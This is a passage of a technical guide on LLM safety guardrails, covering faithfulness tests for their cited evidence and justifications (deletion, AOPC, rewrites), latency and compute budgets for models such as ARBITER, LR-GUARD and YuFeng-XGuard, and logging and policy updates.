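High comprehensiveness means that the guardrail needed the evidence. Sufficiency close to zero means that the evidence alone produces much the same verdict. (Some researchers subtract sufficiency from 1 so that higher is better, so it's worth checking which version a paper uses.)

A guardrail may cite several phrases, and the developer can remove them one after another. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, is the average drop across K such deletions:

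AOPC = (1/K) Σ_k [p(x) − p(x without the first k phrases)].

Suppose a guardrail flags "How do I get onto my neighbour's wifi while she's away without her noticing or leaving a trace?" and cites "neighbour's", "away", "noticing" and "trace". The developer deletes these words one at a time, then does the same with randomly chosen words.

| Words deleted | Cited words: probability of "unsafe" | Drop | Random words: probability of "unsafe" | Drop |
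|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | | 0.92 | |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Average | | 0.51 | | 0.10 |

The AOPC is about 0.51 for the cited words and 0.10 on average for randomly chosen words. The difference, 0.41, is a better measure of how much the cited words matter. Without this random control, a guardrail that is easily confused by damaged text would seem to cite excellent evidence. Subtracting the control also gives a low score to a guardrail that cites nearly the whole prompt, because random deletions would then remove almost the same words. The developer should average over many random draws and match the number of words deleted, and preferably their type, since deleting "or" and "a" is a weak comparison for deleting "trace".

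This test can catch the wifi shortcut. If the student cites "while she's away" and the probability stays at 0.92 without those words, the decision didn't depend on the cited evidence. But if the student cites "neighbour's wifi", deleting the phrase also removes "wifi", so the probability falls and the developer may wrongly conclude that the neighbour mattered. Deleting each word separately would show which one affected the probability.

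### The results for LEG and ARBITER

Islam and Surdeanu tested LEG by masking the one, two or three words it rated most likely to be unsafe, rerunning it, and measuring the effect on the label's F1. The table shows results for the 86-million-parameter version, trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Words masked | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 87.1 | 67.4 |
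| 1 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 63.2 |
| 2 | 52.0 | 80.5 | 56.4 |
| 3 | 40.4 | 77.0 | 37.1 |

Islam and colleagues deleted ARBITER's cited phrases from unsafe prompts that it had correctly flagged, and measured the average probability of "unsafe".

| Phrases deleted | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| First | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| First two | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
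| First three | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| All | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| AOPC | 0.690 | 0.296 | 0.485 |

Over all nine combinations of training and test data, ARBITER's AOPC ranged from 0.296 to 0.699, with a mean of 0.531.

Both papers conclude that the evidence is faithful, but neither describes a control with random words. The drops on Aegis 2.0 are so large that random deletion seems unlikely to explain all of them. The case is weaker on WildGuardMix, where masking three words lowered LEG's F1 by only 10 points, and masking any three words might have caused some of that loss.

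The weak effect on WildGuardMix seems to come more from its test prompts than from training on it. On Aegis 2.0, the LEG model trained on WildGuardMix lost 37 points, and the ARBITER model trained on WildGuardMix had an AOPC of 0.615. WildGuardMix contains many jailbreaks that wrap a harmful request in a long story, so plenty of other clues may remain after a few words are removed.

That would also explain why ARBITER still gave these prompts an average probability of 0.56 after every phrase it had cited was removed. ARBITER hadn't cited whatever kept the probability up. Its phrases may accurately describe part of the evidence, but a reviewer shouldn't assume they cover all of it.

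The two sets of results aren't comparable. F1 changes only when a label flips, so a fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.55 would not change LEG's score at the usual threshold. ARBITER's test also leaves out false alarms, the cases where someone handling an appeal most needs to know what triggered the label.

These tests cover only the marked words and phrases. ARBITER also writes a comparison of the safe and unsafe readings, and deleting phrases from the prompt doesn't show whether that comparison is faithful.

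### Three objections to deleting words

One objection is that deletion produces text unlike anything the guardrail has seen. Without its four cited words, the example above reads "How do I get onto my wifi while she's without her or leaving a?" The guardrail's response to this may be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary prompts. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, point out the same problem with keeping only the cited words. They got similar scores whether they removed the other words or masked them, so masking doesn't obviously solve it. Random deletion helps because the control prompts are garbled too, though perhaps not in the same way.

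A more serious objection is that deletion often removes the harm itself. Deleting "kill someone" from "How do I kill someone?" leaves "How do I?", which is harmless. Any competent guardrail would change its label, however it reached its original decision, so the drop partly reflects the student's ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. A stricter control would delete the phrases that a different guardrail cited for the same prompts. If those deletions cause an equally large drop, the student's phrases are good evidence of harm, but not of anything specific to the student.

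Small rewrites deal with both objections because they keep the prompt grammatical and let the developer choose changes for which two explanations predict different labels. The table lists such changes for a student that labels the wifi prompt "unsafe".

| Rewritten prompt | Label if missing permission mattered | Label if the word "wifi" mattered |
|---|---|---|
| "How do I get onto my own wifi while my neighbour's away?" | safe | unsafe |
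| "My neighbour said I could use her wifi while she's away. How do I connect?" | safe | unsafe |
| "How do I get onto my neighbour's wireless network while she's away?" | unsafe | safe |

The last rewrite is especially useful because, unlike deletion, it removes the suspected trigger while leaving the request just as questionable. The drawback is that someone has to think of the shortcut in advance, write the rewrites, and check that each one changes only what it should.

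The third objection is that deletion tests reward reliance on keywords. A guardrail that flags every prompt containing "kill", and cites "kill" as its evidence, would get an almost perfect score because that evidence is faithful, even though the guardrail is bad. A better guardrail that uses the whole sentence might lose little confidence when a single word is deleted, and so would score worse.

LEG's results give some reason to worry about this. The 86-million-parameter version trained on Aegis 2.0 lost more F1 from masking than the version trained on WildGuardMix on all three test sets. It also flagged 40.0% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which use alarming words in innocent questions, compared with 5.6% for the WildGuardMix version. The version trained on ToxicChat doesn't fit this pattern, though. It lost even more F1 than the Aegis version on two of the three test sets but flagged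 only 6.8% of the harmless prompts.

The remedy is to report both results. If deleting the cited words causes a large drop, few false alarms on prompts like those in XSTest suggest that the guardrail uses the words in context, while many false alarms suggest that the words alone are enough to trigger it.

### Why a low score can mislead too

Even evidence marked by people often does badly on these measures. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) tested human-marked words from six datasets. With RoBERTa, the most accurate model tested overall, average comprehensiveness was only about 0.3 to 0.5. On five of the six datasets, the human evidence was less sufficient for RoBERTa than for much simpler models.

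One cause of low comprehensiveness is redundancy. In a Wikipedia comment with two personal attacks, the annotator had marked only one. Removing the marked attack hardly changed the model's verdict (a comprehensiveness of 0.001), because the other attack was still there. The marked attack alone was enough for the same verdict. A guardrail that cites one of two equally harmful phrases would also get a low comprehensiveness score, even though its evidence isn't wrong.

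Another cause is the model's default answer. A model that classifies an empty text as harmless will keep classifying a harmless comment as harmless whatever the developer deletes. Carton and colleagues therefore divide comprehensiveness by the drop that results from deleting everything. If the guardrail in the worked example gives an empty prompt a probability of 0.12, that drop is 0.80, and deleting the four cited words achieves 0.72 / 0.80 = 90% of it. The correction can't help much with "safe" labels, because the evidence for them is usually the absence of anything harmful, which can't be deleted.

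Carton and colleagues also found that the scores kept fluctuating during training after accuracy had settled. That makes it hard to justify setting a universal pass mark or ranking two guardrails by a small difference in AOPC.

Another problem with sufficiency, Kamp and colleagues argue, is that it mainly reflects how the surrounding words interact with the evidence, not how informative the evidence is. In one film review, the words "the greatest family-oriented" made a model more confident that the review was positive than the full sentence did. Similarly, a guardrail might rate "kill" on its own as more dangerous than "How do I kill a computer process?" If it wrongly flagged the full prompt and cited "kill", it would have excellent sufficiency because the evidence leaves out the context that makes the prompt harmless.

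### Testing free text

A developer can test the phrase "with no sign that she agreed" by adding the missing permission to the wifi prompt, since the prompt has no such phrase to delete. If adding "She gave me the password" changes the label from "unsafe" to "safe", permission affects the verdict. If the label stays the same, her lack of agreement is probably not the real explanation.

A developer can also test a reason-first guardrail by comparing its answers with and without reasoning. Dai and colleagues did this by adding "The answer is" to the prompt, which made their students answer immediately. On one set of unfamiliar questions, the ordinary reason-first student kept only 47.5% of its correct immediate answers after reasoning and corrected about 20% of the wrong ones. The reasoning seems to have changed many answers, often for the worse, although a student trained to reason first may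 also behave oddly when forced to answer immediately.

Running the same comparison on guardrails like GuardReasoner would measure how often the reasoning changes the verdict. The developer would still need the rewrites to check whether the reasoning correctly describes the grounds for that verdict.

Another test is to edit the justification. Wang and colleagues found that correcting it improved performance more when the student was more faithful, as expected if the student's answers depend on the justifications it writes. Such edits test only whether the justification affects the label, not what in the prompt led the student to write that justification.

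### Why agreement with the teacher's phrases is not faithfulness

Comparing a student's phrases with the teacher's is much easier than running any of these experiments, but the comparison leaves out the student's decision. Hase and colleagues similarly criticise scoring explanations by their resemblance to human ones, because this rewards text that sounds like what a person would write whether or not it fits the model's behaviour.

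LEG's comparison with two older explanation methods shows how this can mislead. LIME makes many copies of a prompt with random words missing and records the classifier's probability for each copy. It then fits a simple model that gives every word a weight. Islam and Surdeanu used 1,500 copies per prompt. SHAP also hides groups of words, but chooses the groups to estimate each word's fair share of the prediction. Both methods work on a finished classifier and need no teacher.

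Islam and Surdeanu scored LIME, SHAP and LEG against GPT-4o-mini's annotations. On Aegis 2.0, with the larger models, the word-level F1 was 31.7 for LIME, 45.9 for SHAP and 79.6 for LEG. They conclude that explaining a classifier after training is less effective than training it to mark words.

That is clearly right for matching GPT-4o-mini. But LEG trained on GPT-4o-mini's annotations, while LIME and SHAP used them only to set a cut-off between safe and unsafe words. LIME and SHAP were also explaining a different classifier, which Islam and Surdeanu trained only to label prompts. If that classifier flagged the wifi prompt because of "wifi", and GPT-4o-mini marked only "neighbour's", LIME would score lower for correctly reporting "wifi". So the low scores don't show that LIME or SHAP misdescribed the classifier.

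A fairer comparison would apply all three methods to LEG's own label. The developer would mask the three words that each method ranks highest, mask three random words as a control, and see which choice lowers the probability of "unsafe" most. LIME and SHAP would have some advantage because they also find their words by removing words. The developer could then use small rewrites of the same prompts to check whether LIME and SHAP explain LEG's decision better or only score better on the deletion test.

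## Generating and showing justifications in a running system

Deletion and rewrite tests need several extra runs of the guardrail for each prompt, so running them on all traffic would multiply the compute needed for screening. Writing justifications also takes time, and the operator has to decide which items need one.

If the guardrail writes a justification on every call, auditors get a complete record, including the justifications for harmful items it let through. A reason-first guardrail such as GuardReasoner has to write one every time, because its justification comes before its verdict.

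A label-first guardrail can stop after the label and generate a justification only if the item is unsafe or the score is close to the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, the operator could request a justification for any score above 0.4, which would cover a wifi prompt that scored 0.45 and was allowed.

The guardrail can also generate a justification only when someone asks for one, for instance when a user appeals. This option takes the least compute, but the operator has to keep the prompt, the policy and the exact version of the guardrail. If the guardrail has changed since the decision, the new text justifies a different model's decision.

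### What the extra text costs

Islam and colleagues timed ARBITER on 500 prompts, using one H100 graphics processor. It took 0.664 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.067 for a guardrail that doesn't reason. The overhead in *Safety Through Reasoning* was much smaller. On eight A100 processors, a label-only guardrail took 0.019 seconds per item. Full reasoning added 170.7%, bringing the total to about 0.051 seconds. One-sentence reasoning added 34.9%, bringing it to about 0.026 seconds.

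The difference probably has more to do with the serving software than with the length of the text. *Safety Through Reasoning* used a program that regroups requests as they arrive to keep the processors busy. Its full reasoning averaged about 300 tokens, more than three times ARBITER's limit of 88, so length doesn't explain the difference.

The average time per prompt can also be far shorter than the time a user waits. In their later paper on LR-GUARD, Islam and colleagues report the same 0.664 seconds per prompt for ARBITER when it processes 50 prompts together, so the whole batch takes about 33 seconds. A single prompt takes 9.8 seconds, which is longer than most users would wait for a chatbot to start answering.

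*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* estimates that dropping the reasoning cuts computation by a factor of about 100. Its formula counts each reasoning token as a full pass over the prompt. But guardrails normally store the computation for the prompt and reuse it, so each new token takes about as much computation as one prompt token. For a 300-token prompt and 260 tokens of reasoning, the paper's reasoning model (1.24 billion parameters) would then need about six times as much arithmetic as its model without reasoning (395 million parameters). The difference in waiting time can be larger, because a model has to generate its tokens one after another.

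### A budget for a service that flags 2% of its traffic

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RealGuard*, ran several guardrails under the same conditions and timed the label and the explanation separately. YuFeng-XGuard took 34 milliseconds for the label and another 1,159 for the explanation. ThinkGuard took 38 and 1,453, and their own guardrail, RealGuard, took 57 and 245. GuardReasoner took 792 milliseconds for its reasoning and labels together. All four have 8 billion parameters.

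Suppose a service screens a million items a day, flags 20,000, and receives appeals on 2,000 of those. The table gives the processor hours needed per day, with the measured times counted as processor time.

| Guardrail | Justify every item | Justify flagged items | Justify appealed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner | 220 | 220 | 220 |
| ThinkGuard | 414 | 18.5 | 11.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 331 | 15.8 | 10.0 |
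| RealGuard | 84 | 17.1 | 15.9 |

Justifying every item with YuFeng-XGuard would keep about 14 processors busy around the clock, while justifying only the flagged items would need less than one. Justifying flagged items only when someone appeals would save just six more hours or so of processing. It therefore seems sensible to justify all 20,000 flagged items immediately, while the model version that made the decisions is still running.

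RealGuard writes explanations faster than YuFeng-XGuard but takes longer to label each item. It therefore takes less total time only if more than about 2.5% of items need an explanation.

An operator could also run a fast label-only guardrail on everything and pass the flagged 2% to ARBITER. Based on Islam and colleagues' timings, this would take an average of 0.067 + 0.02 × 0.664 = 0.080 seconds per item. However, ARBITER would classify each flagged item again and might label it safe. Even if the labels matched, ARBITER's reasoning would justify its own decision, not the one that blocked the user. The same problem arises when a dual-mode guardrail labels an item without reasoning and then runs again with it. A disagreement between the two runs is a good reason to send the item to a reviewer.

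### YuFeng-XGuard: the category first, the explanation on request

YuFeng-XGuard's first token is a short code for a category, such as "acc" for Access Control or "sec" for safe. The token's probability serves as a confidence score, and the operator can set a separate threshold for each category. If someone needs the explanation, the model continues and writes it.

The decision rule in *YuFeng-XGuard* can miss harmful items when the probability of harm is split between categories, because it blocks an item only if the most likely category reaches its own threshold. Suppose the wifi prompt gets 45% for Access Control, 35% for Personal Privacy and 20% for safe. With thresholds of 50%, the rule lets the prompt through, even though the two harm categories total 80%. An operator can avoid this by using the total probability of all the harm categories to decide whether to block, and the top category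 only to decide where to send the item.

The developers also tested writing the explanation before the category, on a version trained with 2 million examples. This order lowered F1 in all eight groups of tests, for example from 76.3 to 74.2 on multilingual prompts. After a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct labels and categories, explaining first gave the higher score in six of the eight groups. The developers still released a model that gives the category first, and they left out the reinforcement learning because it brought only small gains in that order and they wanted fast decisions.

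A smaller version, with 0.6 billion parameters, learned from the 8-billion-parameter one. Its training combines two measures of the gap between the teacher's probabilities p and the student's probabilities q:

forward KL = Σ p log(p/q),  reverse KL = Σ q log(q/p).

Forward KL is large when the student gives low probability to text the teacher is likely to produce, while reverse KL is large when the student gives high probability to text the teacher is unlikely to produce. The small version averaged an F1 of 82.5 on prompts and 84.8 on replies, compared with 82.8 and 85.7 for its teacher.

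The small model learned its explanations from the 8-billion-parameter model, which had itself learned from explanations by larger models such as DeepSeek-R1. If an operator took labels from the small model and explanations from the 8-billion-parameter one, each explanation would again describe another model's decision.

### Reasoning without words

Another way to save time is latent reasoning, in which the model reasons without writing out each step as text. A language model normally turns its hidden state, a long list of numbers, into a token and then uses that token as its next input. In latent reasoning, it uses the hidden state itself as the next input. The hidden state can carry more information than one token, so the model may need fewer steps.

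Sai, Wen and Chen used this method to build CoLaGuard in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026). They started with a model that writes out its reasoning in GuardReasoner's style, then replaced the written steps with hidden states, one at a time, until only the labels remained as text. The finished guardrail uses six latent steps and took 342 milliseconds per query, compared with 4,408 for GuardReasoner. Their average F1 scores were nearly identical (83.78 and 83.77). With no latent steps, CoLaGuard's F1 fell to 80.92, so the steps seem to help, although a model trained with them might do badly without them even if they added little.

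CoLaGuard produces no explanation. Sai and colleagues warn that it may have inherited biases from its training data, and that these would be harder to detect than in a guardrail that writes out its reasoning.

RealGuard, called LatentGuard in an earlier version of the paper, adds a separate 1-billion-parameter model to write explanations on request. This "audit decoder" takes the conversation and RealGuard's hidden states as input. It was trained on shortened versions of the reasons in GuardReasoner's training data. Its training signal was blocked from reaching the guardrail, so training the decoder couldn't change RealGuard's decisions.

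They also trained decoders with part of the input missing. A judge model then rated whether each explanation was acceptable, and people who checked 386 of its ratings agreed with 94.8% of them. The results below are for the 8-billion-parameter guardrail.

| What the decoder reads | Acceptable explanations |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the hidden states | 87.7% |
| The conversation only | 83.8% |
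| The hidden states only | 59.0% |

The decoder in the middle row has no information about what RealGuard did, yet it writes acceptable explanations almost as often as the full decoder. It explains why the conversation is harmful or harmless, not why RealGuard gave its label. Most of the full decoder's success could come from doing the same. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a useful explanation need not be causally faithful, and they give an example of a fluent explanation that supports a wrong decision.

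### LR-GUARD

LR-GUARD does all its latent reasoning at once, in the 32 placeholder tokens that replace ARBITER's text, whereas CoLaGuard computes its latent steps one after another.

1. A program adds the tokens after the prompt. Eight stand for the case that the prompt is safe, eight for the case that it is unsafe, and 16 for the comparison.
2. The model computes hidden states for the prompt and all 32 tokens in a single pass. Each token can draw on the ones before it, so the comparison has access to both cases.
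3. The model writes the winner, the label and any evidence phrases.
4. If someone asks for the reasoning, a second adapter (a small set of added weights) reads the stored states and writes the safe case, the unsafe case or the comparison.

Islam and colleagues train both adapters together, with ARBITER as a fixed teacher. The loss is

L = L_distillation + L_decision + L_reconstruction.

The distillation term has two parts. One makes LR-GUARD's label probabilities match ARBITER's. The other compares the hidden states of the two models,

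L_align = Σ_i [1 − cos(h_i, z_i)],

where h_i summarises ARBITER's states while it writes piece i of its reasoning, and z_i summarises LR-GUARD's states at the tokens for the same piece. When ARBITER's label is wrong, training ignores its label and comparison and reduces the weight of its two cases to a quarter. The decision term uses the gold label and the evidence phrases, and the reconstruction term trains the second adapter to reproduce ARBITER's text.

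LR-GUARD had a higher label F1 than ARBITER in six of nine combinations of training and test data, and it was also much faster. The table gives the time per prompt in milliseconds on one H100.

| Guardrail and output | One prompt at a time | 50 prompts together |
|---|---|---|
| ARBITER, reasoning and label | 9,821 | 664 |
| LR-GUARD, label without rebuilt reasoning (the default) | 505 | 61 |
| LR-GUARD, label and rebuilt reasoning | 2,800 | 145 |

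Both LR-GUARD rows include the evidence phrases. Without the rebuilt reasoning, LR-GUARD is 19.4 times as fast as ARBITER on single prompts and 10.9 times as fast in batches of 50.

The last row suggests that leaving out the text accounts for only part of the speed-up. In that row, LR-GUARD writes much the same reasoning as ARBITER in less than a third of the time. Islam and colleagues don't explain why, but ARBITER's code may be slow. If ARBITER could write its reasoning as fast as LR-GUARD rebuilds it, the speed-up would be about 5.5 times for single prompts and 2.4 times in batches.

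### What the rebuilt text is evidence of

The rebuilt text is good evidence of what ARBITER would have written. The annotator who checked 100 reconstructions also compared them with ARBITER's text, and found that LR-GUARD preserved the meaning of the safe case in 89%, the unsafe case in 95%, the comparison in 84%, and all three in 72%.

It is unclear whether the text also describes LR-GUARD's own decision. The state-replacement test showed that the hidden states influence the label, but the researchers replaced the states at all 32 tokens together and took the replacements only from prompts that LR-GUARD had classified correctly. The result would look much the same if the states contained only a verdict.

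The second adapter also has access to the prompt when it rebuilds the reasoning, so it may be able to write ARBITER-style text from the prompt alone, as RealGuard's conversation-only decoder nearly could. Islam and colleagues report no comparable control for LR-GUARD.

In LR-GUARD, unlike RealGuard, joint training means that learning to rebuild the text also changes the guardrail's hidden states. This encourages the states to hold whatever the second adapter needs, even if the decision doesn't use it. For example, a student that flags the wifi prompt because of the word "wifi" could store the neighbour's absence in its states just to help rebuild the sentence about her.

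A researcher could pair the wifi prompt with hidden states from a prompt about making a weapon, then rebuild the reasoning to see where its content comes from. It would be coming mostly from the prompt if the text still described the neighbour, and from the states if it described a weapon. The researcher would still need to make small changes to the prompt to learn whether the facts in the text affected the label.

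### Showing and logging a justification

Reviewers will probably read "Blocked because the user wants to use a neighbour's network" as the actual cause of the decision. If the guardrail wrote that sentence after the label and nobody has tested it, a heading such as "Possible grounds, written after the decision" is more accurate. If the guardrail writes its reasoning before the label, the heading could be "Reasoning written before the decision, not tested".

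The log should let an auditor work out later what kind of text the reviewer saw. An entry for the wifi prompt might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | unsafe, Access Control, score 0.62, threshold 0.50 |
| Versions | guardrail 3.1, policy 12 |
| When the text was written | after the label, two days later, on appeal |
| What wrote it | a separate adapter, guardrail 3.1 |
| Could it have affected the label? | no |
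| Phrase check | "while she's away" occurs in the prompt |
| Deletion check | score without "while she's away": 0.60 |

The deletion check is the most useful entry here. The score hardly moved, so the owner's absence probably had little effect on it, even if the justification cites it as a reason. Reviewers should see that result next to the justification. If a justification hasn't been tested, the field should read "not tested", because a blank could be mistaken for a pass.

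Such checks are fast enough to run on appealed items. YuFeng-XGuard produces ten extra labels in about a third of a second, less than a third of the time it takes to write one explanation. For 2,000 appeals a day, the checks take about 11 minutes of processor time.

Storing the hidden states for later is less practical. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model needs about 130 kilobytes per token at the usual precision, or about 65 megabytes for a 500-token prompt. Storing the prompt and the guardrail version, then recomputing the states, is easier. The operator also has to decide how long it may keep users' prompts, since it can't generate an explanation on request once the prompt is deleted.

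### Do justifications make reviewers more accurate?

The evidence gives little reason to expect that showing justifications will make moderators more accurate. Explanatory tags made Snapchat's moderators faster but no more accurate. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), a case study of content moderation, cites another study that found, in the words of its title, that "feature-based explanations don't help people detect misclassifications of online toxicity". Feature-based explanations point to the parts of the input that influenced a model, so they are similar to evidence phrases.

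Free text might persuade people more. The annotators who relabelled GuardReasoner's test items saw its explanations and often agreed with its labels, but no comparison group relabelled the items without seeing the explanations. It is therefore unclear whether the explanations helped the annotators label correctly or led them into mistakes.

An operator can measure both effects with its own reviewers. Suppose they judge 400 flagged items with known correct labels, 100 of which the guardrail got wrong. Half the reviewers, chosen at random, see only the guardrail's label, and the others also see its justification. The results might look like this.

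| | Label only | Label and justification |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags upheld, out of 300 | 270 | 285 |
| Wrong flags overturned, out of 100 | 60 | 45 |
| Overall accuracy | 82.5% | 82.5% |

Overall accuracy is the same in both groups, but the justifications have made reviewers more likely to accept the guardrail's decisions, whether right or wrong. This harms users the guardrail wrongly blocked, because reviewers are less likely to reverse the block. The trial should therefore report accuracy separately for the guardrail's correct and incorrect decisions. It should also use the guardrail's real mistakes, because errors invented for the test may be easier to spot.

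If reviewers trust the justifications too much, the operator can ask them to choose a label before seeing the justification. This is a "cognitive forcing function", a design that makes people think before they accept advice. Another study cited in the same paper reports in its title that such functions "can reduce overreliance on AI". The extra step takes time, so it could cancel out the modest gain in speed that tags gave Snapchat's moderators.

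### When the policy or the categories change

Some changes need no retraining, because the 8-billion-parameter YuFeng-XGuard accepts new rules in its instructions. These rules can add a category, or widen or narrow an existing one. For example, the router company could write that Access Control applies only when the user says they lack permission. The small version was not trained to follow such rules.

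To teach the student model to follow such rules, the developers had a teacher model write new rules for existing examples. Some rules kept the original judgement and others reversed it. The teacher then judged each example again from the text and the rules alone, and another model discarded inconsistent results. Because the right answer for the same text could change with the rules, the student had to use the rules to judge it correctly.

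This worked better for new categories than for changed ones. On a test with added e-commerce rules, YuFeng-XGuard had 99% precision and 84% recall. In one example, it applied a new restricted-goods category to a request to advertise a mousetrap that can catch weasels. When the rules widened or narrowed existing categories, recall was 89% but precision was only 65%, so about a third of its flags were wrong. This may be because the new instruction has to override definitions the model learned during training. The general-purpose models in the comparison also had low precision on this test, so the task may just be hard.

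*Safety Through Reasoning* recommends running a dual-mode guardrail without reasoning while the policy stays the same and with reasoning when the policy changes. In the same paper, adding training conversations with lists of allowed and forbidden topics improved performance on custom policies, and average F1 rose from 87.1 to 89.3.

If the change is large enough to need retraining, the operator has to revise the stored records as well as the labels.

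| Change | Labels and categories | Justifications |
|---|---|---|
| Merge two categories | a program can convert them | replace any that name an old category |
| Split a category | choose a new category for each item in it | rewrite any that don't fit the new definition |
| Add a harm category | look for "safe" items that are now unsafe | write new ones for those items |
| Narrow a category | relabel the items that are now allowed | replace theirs, and check the rest for the old rule |

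The last check is easy to forget. Suppose the company decides to allow questions about shared networks but still blocks the wifi prompt. The label stays "unsafe", but a stored justification that "using another person's network is always prohibited" is now wrong. A student trained on that justification would keep stating a rule the company has dropped.

When one guardrail learns from another, the developer needs to update the teacher first. For LR-GUARD, the developer would retrain ARBITER on the new records, then use it to train LR-GUARD and its second adapter. If the developer updated only LR-GUARD's labels, LR-GUARD would still rebuild arguments based on the old policy. The operator would also have to set new thresholds and repeat the faithfulness tests, because the retrained model may depend on different words.

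Logged justifications should stay unchanged, along with the number of the policy that applied. If a user appeals a decision made under policy 12 after policy 13 takes effect, an explanation from the new guardrail could cite a rule that didn't exist when the user was blocked. The operator can still run the prompt through the new guardrail to see whether the block should stand, but should log the result as a new decision.
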